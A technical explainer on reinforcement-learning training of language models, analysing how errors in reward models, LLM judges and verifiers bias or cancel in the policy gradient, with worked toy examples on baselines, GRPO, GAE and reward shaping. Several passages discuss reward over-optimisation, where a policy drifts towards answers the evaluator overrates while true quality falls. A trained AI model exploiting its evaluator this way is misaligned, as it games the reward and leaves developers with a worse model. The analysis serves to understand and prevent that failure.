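# When a wrong reward model or judge still improves a policy

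## How a reward model or judge steers a policy update

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rating its outputs and making the highly rated ones more likely. Developers of language models use it after pretraining to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions or a model that reasons through math problems. The ratings usually come from another model or a program, and some are wrong. A reward model overrates some bad answers, an LLM misgrades some essays, and unit tests pass some broken code. Training on these ratings often improves the model anyway, but sometimes makes it worse. The formula for a single training update shows why the overall accuracy of the ratings is a poor guide to which will happen.

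A round of training starts with a prompt x, such as a medical question. The model being trained, called the policy, is a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible answers y, determined by the model's parameters θ. The training program samples some answers from the policy. An evaluator gives each answer a numerical rating r̂(y), and an optimiser adjusts θ to make highly rated answers more probable. The developers want to raise the true reward r*(y), which for the medical question might be the grade a careful physician would give. They almost never have that grade for every answer.

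Experimenters face the same gap, so they use a stand-in for the true reward. For example, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated the ratings of one strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth and trained policies on other reward models. Strictly, such results measure agreement with the stand-in, which has its own errors.

### Where the ratings come from

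In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and the reward model then rates the policy's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this procedure to GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models.

LLM-as-judge training uses a language model to grade answers, often against a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes one common way to compute the grade. Each prompt has a list of weighted criteria, with positive weights for things the answer should contain and negative weights for things it should avoid. The judge returns 1 or 0 for each criterion, and the grade is the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the total positive weight. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the right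 drug and 3 for the right dose, and take off 4 for recommending a dangerous combination. An answer that names the drug, gets the dose wrong and recommends the combination should score (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. A judge that overlooks the combination gives it 5/8 = 0.625, so one wrong verdict produces an evaluator error, e = r̂ − r*, of 0.5.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which a program replaces the reward model. The program gives a fixed reward if the answer matches a known solution or satisfies a stated constraint, and nothing otherwise. Even with such a program, r̂ and r* can differ. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and that unit tests are always incomplete.

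### The policy gradient

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The expected reward of the policy is

J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over all answers y.

Only π depends on θ, so the gradient is ∇J = Σ ∇π(y) r(y). Nobody can estimate that sum by sampling as it stands, because ∇π(y) is not a probability. The chain rule for the logarithm supplies the missing factor: ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). Writing s(y) for ∇log π(y),

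∇J = Σ π(y) s(y) r(y) = E[s(y) r(y)].

This is the policy gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward fastest. To estimate it, one samples answers from the policy, multiplies each answer's s(y) by its reward, and averages. The estimate does not require the reward's derivative or its value on answers that were not sampled. With many prompts, one also averages over the prompts.

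The score vector s(y) has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that makes answer y more likely. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a language model's score vector is the sum of one gradient per token. The reward determines how far the update moves the parameters along this vector, and whether it moves them forwards or backwards. In *Lecture 3* of his course on post-training, Lambert compares the average over samples to a ballot: "what survives is the net vote across the batch".

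A toy policy, for example, gives a correct answer with probability 0.3, a confident wrong answer with probability 0.2 and a hedged wrong answer with probability 0.5. It has one parameter per answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its parameter (a softmax). The score vector of the correct answer has one minus that answer's probability in its own place and minus the other answers' probabilities in theirs, which gives (0.7, −0.2, −0.5). The true reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, so only the correct answer contributes to the policy gradient, which is 0.3 × (0.7, −0.2, −0.5) = (0.21, −0.06, −0.15).

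Common methods elaborate on this formula. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clips the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, which removes the incentive to move far in one update. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean rating from each rating and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this step and a division by answer length.

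Many set-ups also include a KL penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The policy then maximises E[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref). InstructGPT's developers added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Developers who train on rule-based checkers often leave it out. Liu and colleagues argue that this is justified because a rule, unlike a reward model, does not lose accuracy when the policy drifts. Their argument is reasonable for a sound rule, but less so for a checker with the faults that Shang and colleagues list.

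### A critic and a replacement reward

Lambert counts four models that PPO keeps in memory during RLHF: the policy, the frozen reference, a value function and a reward model. The value function and reward model are both evaluators, but they serve different purposes.

The value function, or critic, estimates the return, which is the total reward still to come from a given point. In classical reinforcement learning, the training program observes the true reward from the environment, and the critic, which is trained to predict the observed return, mainly makes the gradient estimate less noisy. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023) explains that a critic fitted to complete returns with a suitably shrinking learning rate converges to their least-squares best fit. A reward model or judge, by contrast, replaces the true reward, so its score is the only information about quality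 available during training.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that a critic of the right form (a compatible evaluator) gives exactly the true gradient even where its individual values are wrong. The proof requires the critic's errors to be orthogonal to the score vectors, on average over the current policy's actions, so it does not cover inaccurate reward models in general. Fitting the critic by least squares to unbiased estimates of the true return, on actions from the current policy, meets this requirement. The paper's convergence theorem assumes that the critic is refitted at every policy update.

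The errors of a standard reward model need not be orthogonal to the score vectors of the policy it is later used to train. Its developers fit it to preference comparisons, often between answers that other models wrote, and then freeze it. An off-the-shelf LLM judge has no such guarantee either, and it may never have been fitted to true rewards for the task at all. The run doesn't correct these errors. When a critic predicts too high a return, the next observed return pulls the prediction down, but nothing in the run lowers the rating of an overrated answer. The critic in an RLHF run cannot help, because its targets are returns computed from the reward model's ratings, so even a perfect critic would reproduce the errors in r̂.

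The theorem still applies to a replacement reward that meets its conditions, but the training procedure no longer enforces those conditions, so someone has to check them.

### What an evaluator's error does to one update

Training on ratings puts r̂ where the policy gradient has r. Substituting r̂ = r* + e gives

E[s r̂] = E[s r*] + E[s e].

The expected update is the true gradient plus a bias, which is the average of each answer's error times its score vector. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses the same decomposition and calls the bias the "hacking gradient", because the optimiser follows it along with the true gradient and so shifts probability towards overrated answers. The name fits when the bias makes the policy worse, but the bias can also be zero or point the same way as the true gradient.

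The error affects one expected step only through the average E[s e], where large errors can cancel while smaller ones add up. The table shows this for three faulty evaluators of the toy policy. Each update lists its entries in the order correct, confident wrong, hedged wrong. The last column gives the inner product of the update with the true gradient, which is the rate at which a small step raises the true reward.

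| Evaluator | Average size of error | Expected update | Inner product with true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | (0.210, −0.060, −0.150) | 0.070 |
| Rates every answer 5 too high | 5 | (0.210, −0.060, −0.150) | 0.070 |
| Overrates the confident wrong answer by 1.2 | 0.24 | (0.138, 0.132, −0.270) | 0.062 |
| Overrates the hedged wrong answer by 1.5 | 0.75 | (−0.015, −0.210, 0.225) | −0.024 |

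The evaluator with by far the largest errors does not change the expected update, because its error is the same for every answer and score vectors average to zero under the policy. Trainers can subtract a baseline for the same reason. The evaluator that overrates the hedged answer reverses the update, even though its average error is less than a sixth as large. The policy already produces that answer half the time, which gives the error a large weight in the update.

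A KL penalty doesn't change the bias. The penalty depends on the two policies' probabilities and not on the ratings, so it adds the same term whether the policy trains on r̂ or on r*. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the ratings, so a faulty evaluator also changes how much each prompt counts, and the identity holds exactly only for the update without that division.

If the size of the error is not what matters, agreement with a reference should only loosely predict how well training goes, and Plesner and colleagues found roughly this. They trained Qwen3 8B on medical questions with a range of judges and compared the judges' verdicts with those of three frontier models. Measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, GPT oss 20B agreed with the frontier models more closely than Grok 4.20 did. But the policy trained on GPT oss 20B's ratings scored 0.37, against 0.46 for the policy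 trained on Grok's. F1 counts verdicts on separate criteria and, as they note, does not measure whether the weighted ratings give competing answers the same relative advantages. This is one pair from a larger comparison in which some very weak judges did harm, so agreement still carries some information.

### Three claims about a wrong evaluator

Someone who reports that an inaccurate evaluator "works" could mean any of the following.

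- **The update is exact.** E[s e] = 0, so the expected update equals the policy gradient of the true reward.
- **The update helps for now.** E[s r̂] has a positive inner product with E[s r*], so a small enough step along it raises the true reward. Sutton and colleagues credit this weaker guarantee, for a special case, to work by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan in 1995.
- **Training ends at a good policy.**

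Each can hold without the next. Exactness almost implies improvement, because an expected update equal to a nonzero true gradient has a positive inner product with that gradient. If the true gradient is zero, an exact update changes nothing. Exactness also describes only the average update. An actual step comes from a finite batch and has a finite length, so even without bias it can lower the true reward if it is too noisy or too long.

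Exact updates at every step do not guarantee a good final policy either. The convergence theorem of Sutton and colleagues guarantees only a local optimum. Shang and colleagues proved that even with exact gradients of the true reward, training a softmax policy can stall around a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out improbable enough.

The evaluator that overrates the confident wrong answer can improve the policy at first and later make it worse. It rates that answer at 1.2 and the correct answer at 1, yet its first update is nearly as good as the true one (0.062 against 0.070). If the toy policy follows the expected update in small steps, with no KL penalty, the true reward climbs from 0.30 to about 0.47 and then falls towards zero as the policy gives the confident wrong answer more and more often. Language models trained on judges can follow the same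 course. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on fine-tuned judges that graded without reasoning first. The training judge's ratings kept rising, while those of the stronger judge that stood in for the truth began to fall.

A policy can reach a good end point without exact updates. Shang and colleagues trained a small softmax policy on a true reward of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest, and the policy got stuck on the mediocre answer. When they wrongly lowered the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

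## Find the errors that cancel in the update

The first errors to look for in an evaluator are those that are the same for every answer to a question. If a reward model rates every answer to one medical question 5 points too high and every answer to the next question 3 points too low, neither error changes the expected update.

### Why a constant error vanishes

Let b(x) be any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer y. For a fixed prompt,

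E[s(y) b(x)] = b(x) Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b(x) Σ ∇π(y|x) = b(x) ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0.

The second step uses π ∇log π = ∇π, the identity behind the policy gradient. The last step works because the probabilities add up to 1 for any parameters. In the toy policy, the score vectors of the three answers are (0.7, −0.2, −0.5), (−0.3, 0.8, −0.5) and (−0.3, −0.2, 0.5). Weighted by the answers' probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, they sum to zero in every component.

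An evaluator's error can therefore be split into a part b(x) that is the same for all answers to the prompt x and a remainder that differs between answers. Only the remainder can change the expected update. Sutton and colleagues make the same point about critics, whose estimates need to be accurate about the relative values of the actions in each state, but not about their absolute level or how values vary between states.

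This makes accuracy on a test set that mixes prompts hard to interpret. Suppose an evaluator gets every difference between answers to the same prompt right but adds a large random constant to all its ratings for each prompt. Its ratings would correlate poorly with the true reward across the test set, but its expected update would be the same as the true reward's. An evaluator that gave every answer the average true reward for its prompt could correlate well with the true reward, because some prompts are much harder than others, but its expected update would be zero.

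### Reward models fitted to comparisons

Most reward models in RLHF contain an arbitrary constant of this kind. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two ratings into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)))).

The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings. It predicts that people prefer the first answer 73% of the time whether the ratings are 4 and 3 or −96 and −97. Adding a constant c(x) to every rating for a prompt x leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot determine c(x), however many there are. Its value depends on how the network was initialised and how it generalises.

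By the proof above, the expected policy update does not depend on c(x) either. A rating of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show that the first answer is better, but the policy gradient does not depend on that comparison. The rating differences between answers to the same prompt may still be wrong.

### What brings the constant back

The proof applies when the rating multiplies the score vector directly. Many training programs transform the ratings first, which can turn the constant into an error that differs between answers.

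A threshold is the simplest example of how a constant error can fail to cancel. Suppose the program counts any rating above 0.5 as a pass, and the true ratings are 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. If the evaluator adds 0.6 to every rating on a prompt, all the answers pass. If it subtracts 0.6, they all fail. Either way, the policy learns nothing from that prompt because every answer gets the same result.

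Nonlinear rescaling does similar damage more gradually. The logistic function, which squashes ratings into the range 0 to 1, turns ratings of 2 and 0 into 0.88 and 0.50. Adding 5 to both ratings makes them 7 and 5, which the function turns into 0.999 and 0.993, so the gap between the two answers shrinks by a factor of 66.

Multiplying a rating by a factor that depends on the answer can reverse which answer is preferred. Suppose a developer halves the rating of any answer over 500 words to discourage long answers, and the reward model adds a constant −5 to every rating on some prompt, so that a short correct answer gets −4 and a long wrong answer gets −5. Halving raises the long answer's rating to −2.5, which is higher than the correct answer's.

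Filtering across prompts is risky for the same reason. Suppose a program trains on the four highest-rated answers from two prompts, each with two correct and two wrong answers. With accurate ratings, it keeps the four correct ones. If the evaluator adds 5 to every rating for the first prompt, the program keeps all four answers to that prompt, including the wrong ones, and none to the second. The added constant doesn't affect filters that use only the spread of ratings within a prompt. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that these groups contribute nothing to a GRPO update anyway.

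The proof also holds only if the answers come from the current policy. Suppose the toy policy has moved to probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, but the program reuses answers sampled at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The score vectors then average to (−0.1, 0, 0.1), so a constant of 5 adds (−0.5, 0, 0.5) to the update. This is larger than the useful signal and pushes the policy back toward its old probabilities. Reweighting each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one makes the average zero again, but PPO's clipping removes some of the terms that have to cancel.

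Subtracting the prompt's average rating first prevents all of these problems, because the subtraction also removes the constant. A threshold or length penalty then acts on ratings relative to that average, so the developer has to choose it accordingly.

### A wrong critic used only as a baseline

Subtracting any b(x) doesn't change the expected update, so trainers can choose one that makes the update less noisy. A poor choice adds noise but no bias. This added noise is the only harm a wrong value function can do when it is used only as a baseline.

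To find the best baseline for a prompt, measure the noise by the variance of the estimate from a single answer, E[‖s‖² (r − b)²] − ‖E[s r]‖². The second term does not contain b. Setting the derivative of the first to zero gives

b* = E[‖s‖² r] / E[‖s‖²].

The baseline that minimizes variance, b*, is an average reward that gives more weight to answers with long score vectors s. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001) showed in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* that any other baseline b increases the variance by a weighted squared distance from b*. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), on training language agents, gives this increase for a single state as E[‖s‖²] (b − b*)².

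In the toy policy, E[‖s‖²] is 0.62 and b* is 0.377, slightly above the mean true reward of 0.3. The expected update is the same in every row of the table.

| Baseline | Variance of a one-answer estimate |
|---|---|
| Best baseline, 0.377 | 0.075 |
| Mean true reward, 0.3 | 0.079 |
| None | 0.164 |
| Critic that is 5 too high, 5.3 | 15.1 |

To estimate the gradient equally well, the program would need about 200 times as many answers with the bad critic as with the best baseline. Every sampled answer, including the correct one, gets a negative weight, and the policy improves on average only because the update pushes the correct answer down less than the wrong ones. That much noise could easily make a run with a limited budget fail. The same formula applies when an evaluator has a constant error and nobody subtracts a baseline. If the evaluator rates every answer 5 too high, the variance is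 18.0.

The table also suggests that the exact optimum matters little once the baseline is near the mean. Computing b* for a language model would require the norm of every answer's score vector, ‖s‖. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) approximates b* by assuming that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size. This makes ‖s‖² proportional to the number of tokens, so b* becomes an average of the ratings weighted by answer length. The method scored 95.3% on the MATH-500 benchmark, 68.5% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025, while GRPO scored 95.1%, 68.0% and 50.2%. The method also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so even these small differences may not come from the baseline. It estimates b* from the same group of answers that it rates, so each answer influences its own baseline, which violates an assumption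 of the proof.

### When the critic's errors reach the update

PPO usually gives the critic a larger role. A language model writes one token at a time, so let h_t stand for the prompt and the first t tokens, and V(h_t) for the critic's prediction of the return from there. V is zero once the answer is finished. After the model chooses the next token, the program can compare the critic's predictions before and after:

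δ_t = r_t + γV(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t).

Here r_t is the reward for that token, often zero until the end, and γ is a discount on later rewards, which Lambert says is typically 1 for language models. Bootstrapping means using a prediction such as V(h_{t+1}) in place of rewards that have not arrived yet. It reduces noise because the estimate does not have to depend on one random continuation.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined these differences into an advantage estimate with an adjustable parameter λ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, it is

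A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

Collecting the critic's predictions shows where its errors go:

A_t = −V(h_t) + (r_t + λr_{t+1} + λ²r_{t+2} + …) + (1 − λ)(V(h_{t+1}) + λV(h_{t+2}) + …).

The term −V(h_t) is a baseline because the critic makes that prediction before the model chooses the token. The predictions in the last bracket are made after the choice and depend on it. At λ = 1 the bracket drops out, and A_t is the observed return minus V(h_t). Schulman and colleagues show that λ = 1 therefore adds no bias however wrong the critic is, while λ < 1 adds bias only if the critic is wrong. Setting γ below 1 biases the gradient of the undiscounted reward even with a perfect critic.

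Suppose a solution can start with either of two methods that both lead to a correct answer half the time, but the critic predicts 0.5 after the first and 0.8 after the second. At λ = 0, the update wrongly favours the second method by 0.3, while at λ = 1 it favours neither.

Lambert lists 0.95 as a typical λ for language models. At that value, if the only reward arrives with the last token, a token 100 places earlier receives it with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Nearly everything else that distinguishes one token choice from another at that point comes from the critic.

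Even a constant error does harm under bootstrapping. Suppose the critic overestimates the value of every unfinished answer by ε. If K more tokens follow the current one, the last bracket contributes an error of ε(1 − λᴷ), which grows with K. Because the overestimate applies only until the answer ends, it favours longer answers. This effect disappears at λ = 1.

Schulman and colleagues nonetheless recommend λ below 1, because the reduction in noise is often worth a little bias when the critic is reasonably accurate. They also warn that bias is worse than noise, since even unlimited samples do not remove it. A developer who doubts the critic can set λ = 1 and collect more samples. This removes the critic's errors but not the reward model's.

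The critic can also be trained by bootstrapping, with targets built from its current value function. Ahilan notes that these targets are biased when the value function is wrong, while complete returns are not. Bootstrapping can therefore carry the critic's errors from later states back to earlier ones.

### Baselines from a group of answers

GRPO and several related methods sample G answers to a prompt and use the group's ratings, rather than a critic, as the baseline. The leave-one-out version compares each answer's rating with the average rating of the other G − 1 answers. Those answers are independent of the one being rated, so the baseline proof applies and the expected update is exact.

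GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group instead, which includes the answer itself. The mean is (r_i + (G − 1)b_i)/G, where b_i is the average of the others, so

r_i − mean = (1 − 1/G)(r_i − b_i).

The expected gradient therefore shrinks to 1 − 1/G of its size but keeps its direction. That fraction is 0.875 for G = 8 and 0.5 for G = 2. In Lambert's example, four answers have ratings of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The best answer beats the average of the other three by 0.333 and the mean of all four by 0.25, which is three quarters as much. Adding 5 to all four ratings changes neither difference, so a group baseline removes any constant the evaluator adds to every rating in the group from each sampled update, not just on average.

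Liu et al. and Bay and Yearick both observe that adjusting the learning rate can offset the shrinkage. This requires the groups to be the same size. If some groups lose answers, for instance because a judge fails to return a grade, their prompts count for slightly less.

### Dividing by the spread and by the length

After subtracting the mean, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's ratings. For pass/fail ratings, Bay and Yearick derived exactly what this does. If k of the G answers pass, the update for that prompt is

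(√(k(G − k))/G) × (mean score vector of passing answers − mean score vector of failing answers).

The first factor is the standard deviation, but it would be the square of that without the division. Suppose one answer in eight passes on one prompt and four in eight pass on another, and the difference between the mean score vectors is equally large for both. The harder prompt's update is then 66% as large as the other's with the division and 44% as large without it.

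GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, as Liu and colleagues described. In the limit of large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. An improvement of one percentage point then counts in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. This weighting changes only the size of the step for a single prompt, but it also changes the direction when prompts share parameters, so the update is no longer the gradient of the true reward even when every rating is right.

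The division can still be useful. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts with difficulties taken from a real mathematics dataset. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each prompt had its own single parameter, so extra effort on hard prompts could not reduce success on the others, though it might in a language model.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels errors of scale. If a reward model multiplies all its ratings on a prompt by the same positive factor, the standard deviation changes by that factor too, so the advantages stay the same. But when a judge can barely tell the answers apart, GRPO magnifies whatever noise separates their ratings. In a group of two, ratings of 0.70 and 0.71 produce the same advantages as ratings of 0 and 1. Wrong verdicts also change the standard deviation, an effect that El Mansouri,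 Izzati and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Noise-corrected GRPO*.

GRPO also divides by the length of each answer. Liu and colleagues explain that this reinforces short correct answers more per token than long ones and penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, so training favors longer answers when the policy is wrong. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula does not include it.

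Dr. GRPO drops both divisions, which leaves the rating minus the group mean. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, GRPO kept producing longer answers after its reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. The effect on accuracy can be small. In 80-step runs with a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, reported in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. Its average gain was smaller than the difference between the two seeds.

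Dividing the update by answer length also breaks the baseline proof, so a constant added to the ratings no longer cancels. If T is the length of the answer, then E[s/T] equals ∇E[1/T], the direction that makes answers shorter on average, and this is usually not zero. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) studies methods that sample one answer per prompt and subtract the mean rating of the whole batch. That mean does not remove a constant that differs between prompts. An evaluator's constant pushes the policy towards shorter answers on prompts where it is above average and towards longer ones where it is below. GRPO avoids this particular problem by subtracting the prompt's own mean before dividing by length.

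Dividing by length can reverse an update even when every rating is correct. In Schwab's example, a policy gives a 100-token wrong answer with probability 0.1, a one-token correct answer with probability 0.1 and a 100-token correct answer with probability 0.8. The short correct answer gets 100 times the weight per token and gains probability, partly at the expense of the long correct answer. The policy relies on the long correct answer so heavily that its failure rate rises. This happens only when the short answer is more than about 33 times shorter than the others. In a separate simulation, length-normalised training first lost reward, then recovered and overtook training without the division, so a reversed update does not determine how a run will end.

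### Step-by-step ratings that cancel

Some developers have a judge rate a written solution after every step, so that the policy gets feedback before the final answer. Wrong step ratings would normally bias the update. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a way of adding them that leaves the best policy unchanged however wrong they are, called potential-based reward shaping. The bonus for moving from one state to the next is

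γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the states before and after the step (not score vectors), and Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. In a written solution the state is the text so far, and Φ can be the judge's rating of how promising it looks.

Over a solution with T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(h₁) − Φ(h₀)) + γ(γΦ(h₂) − Φ(h₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(h_T) − Φ(h_{T−1})) = γᵀΦ(h_T) − Φ(h₀).

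Every intermediate rating appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Φ(h₀) depends only on the prompt, so it acts as a baseline. Φ(h_T), the judge's rating of the finished solution, does not cancel, so the trainer has to set the potential of every finished solution to zero.

Take a four-step solution with γ = 1.

| Solution so far | Potential | Bonus for the latest step |
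|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.4 | |
| After step 1 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| After step 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| After step 3 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| After step 4, finished | 0 (set by the trainer) | −0.9 |

The bonuses sum to −0.4, as they would for any other solution to this prompt, however the judge rated its steps. If the trainer left out the terminal condition and used a final rating of 0.95, the sum would be 0.55 and would include the judge's full rating of the finished solution, along with any error in it. A solution that hits the length limit also needs a final potential of zero, or the policy could get a bonus for stopping at a promising point.

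Using the ratings themselves as rewards, instead of the differences between them, gives no such protection. The first three steps above would receive a total reward of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.8, and a policy could raise its total by splitting the same argument into more steps.

The cancellation also limits how much the ratings can help. When γ = 1, the bonuses from any later step t onwards sum to −Φ(h_t), which is again a baseline. Correct step ratings can therefore reduce noise, but they cannot change the expected update. In a method that gives each answer a single total rating, such as GRPO in its usual form, the bonuses add the same constant to every answer and have no effect.

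To get more out of the step ratings, a trainer has to discount later bonuses more steeply than the task does, and then the bonuses no longer cancel. Schulman and colleagues show that their advantage estimate does this by using the critic as the potential and discounting the shaped rewards by γλ. With λ below 1, a good critic gives each step earlier and less noisy credit, but a bad critic biases the update.

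## Find the errors the policy cannot act on

A constant error cancels for every policy, but whether other errors cancel depends on what the policy's parameters can change. If the evaluator's error e on each answer is fixed, the bias E[s e] is the gradient of E[e], the policy's average error. The bias is therefore zero exactly when small parameter changes don't affect that average to first order. For example, a reward model that overrates answers in French doesn't bias the update if small parameter changes don't change how often the policy answers in French.

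### One parameter and three answers

For example, a policy might give one of three answers, A, B or C, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, each answer has probability 1/3. The policy has one parameter, so each score vector at that point is a single number: 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. A small increase in θ moves probability from B to A and, to first order, leaves C's probability unchanged.

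The true rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so the policy gradient is

(1 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 0 × 0)/3 = −1/3.

Following it lowers θ, which makes B, the best answer, more likely.

Suppose an evaluator rates A, B and C at 6, 7 and 50 instead of giving their true rewards. It rates C, the worst answer, far above the others, yet its expected update is (6 − 7)/3 = −1/3, the same as the true gradient. It overrates A and B by 5 points each, and those errors cancel. Its 50-point error on C has no effect because a small change in θ doesn't change how often the policy gives C.

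Here the cancellation is a matter of luck. The compatibility theorem gives a way to produce it on purpose.

### The compatibility theorem

Sutton and colleagues showed how to fit an evaluator whose errors always cancel in this way for the policy that supplied the data. Konda and Tsitsiklis reached the same insight independently and developed it in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2003). The evaluator has one weight for each parameter of the policy and rates an answer as

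r̂(y) = w · s(y) + b.

The trainer samples answers from the current policy and chooses w and b to minimise the mean squared error, E[(r*(y) − w · s(y) − b)²]. The resulting update is provably exact, meaning that E[s r̂] = E[s r*].

The proof takes two lines. At the minimum, the derivative of the squared error with respect to w is zero:

−2 E[(r* − r̂) s] = 0.

Rearranging gives E[s r̂] = E[s r*].

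The linear form matters because it makes the derivative of a rating with respect to w equal to the score vector, which multiplies the error in the policy update. Least squares always leaves an error orthogonal to this derivative, so the error averages out of the update. The samples must come from the current policy so that the squared error and the policy gradient are averaged over the same distribution. Measurements of r* can be noisy as long as they are unbiased, because the noise averages to zero.

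With many prompts, the average is also taken over prompts. All prompts share one w, but each can have its own b. When actions come in sequence, the expected return after each action replaces r*. Score vectors average to zero on each prompt, so w · s(y) does too. Sutton and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the fitted function as an estimate of the advantage.

In the example, w = E[s r*]/E[s²] = (−1/3)/(2/3) = −0.5. Without b, which cancels, the fitted ratings are −0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Their update is (−0.5 − 0.5)/3 = −1/3, as the theorem requires. But the fit wrongly ranks C above A, whose true reward is higher.

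The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The ratings 6, 7 and 50 are neither linear in the score vectors nor fitted to anything, but their error happens to be orthogonal too. The theorem is useful because it guarantees this orthogonality even when the errors are unknown.

If a program fits w to a batch and uses the fitted ratings to compute the update on that same batch, the least-squares condition makes the update identical to the one from the measured rewards, so the fit saves no true rewards. The benefit comes from carrying w over from earlier batches, which makes the estimate less noisy. Konda and Tsitsiklis point out that earlier observations stay informative as long as the policy changes slowly.

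### The update as a projection

Konda and Tsitsiklis also explain geometrically which errors cancel. The ratings of all possible answers form one long list, and the inner product of two lists f and g is defined as E[f g], which weights each answer by its probability. Each policy parameter also has a list, which contains its entry in every answer's score vector. The policy gradient with respect to that parameter is the inner product of its list with the list of true rewards.

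The gradient thus depends on the true rewards only through their projection onto the space that the parameters' lists span. Least squares computes this projection and discards the orthogonal part, which has no effect on the gradient.

With three answers, one can do the whole calculation by hand. The true rewards average 1, and subtracting that leaves (0, 1, −1), which splits into two parts:

(0, 1, −1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, −1).

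The first part is the compatible fit. The second is orthogonal to the score list (1, −1, 0), so the policy cannot act on it. The mean squares of the two parts are 1/6 and 1/2, which sum to the true reward's variance, 2/3. Most people would reject a reward model that explains only a quarter of the variance, as the compatible fit does, but it gives this policy the same gradient as the true reward at its current parameters.

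The evaluator can also have more features than the theorem requires. Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that the gradient stays exact if its features span a larger space, provided that space contains all the parameters' score lists. They give two reasons for adding features. First, some score lists may be close to zero or nearly duplicate each other, which makes the regression unstable. Second, a critic that bootstraps with λ below 1 computes only an approximate projection, which extra features can improve.

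### The fitted weights are the natural gradient

The weights w have a meaning of their own. Writing out the least-squares condition gives

E[s sᵀ] w = E[s r*], so w = F⁻¹ ∇J,

where F = E[s sᵀ] is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how much the policy's probabilities change when the parameters do. Kakade (2001) proved in *A Natural Policy Gradient* that w is therefore the natural gradient: the direction that raises expected reward fastest for a given change in the policy's behaviour, where the ordinary gradient does so for a given change in its parameters. In the example F is 2/3, the gradient is −1/3 and w is −0.5.

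Kakade also showed what a small step of size α along w does to each answer:

new π(y) ≈ π(y) × (1 + α w · s(y)).

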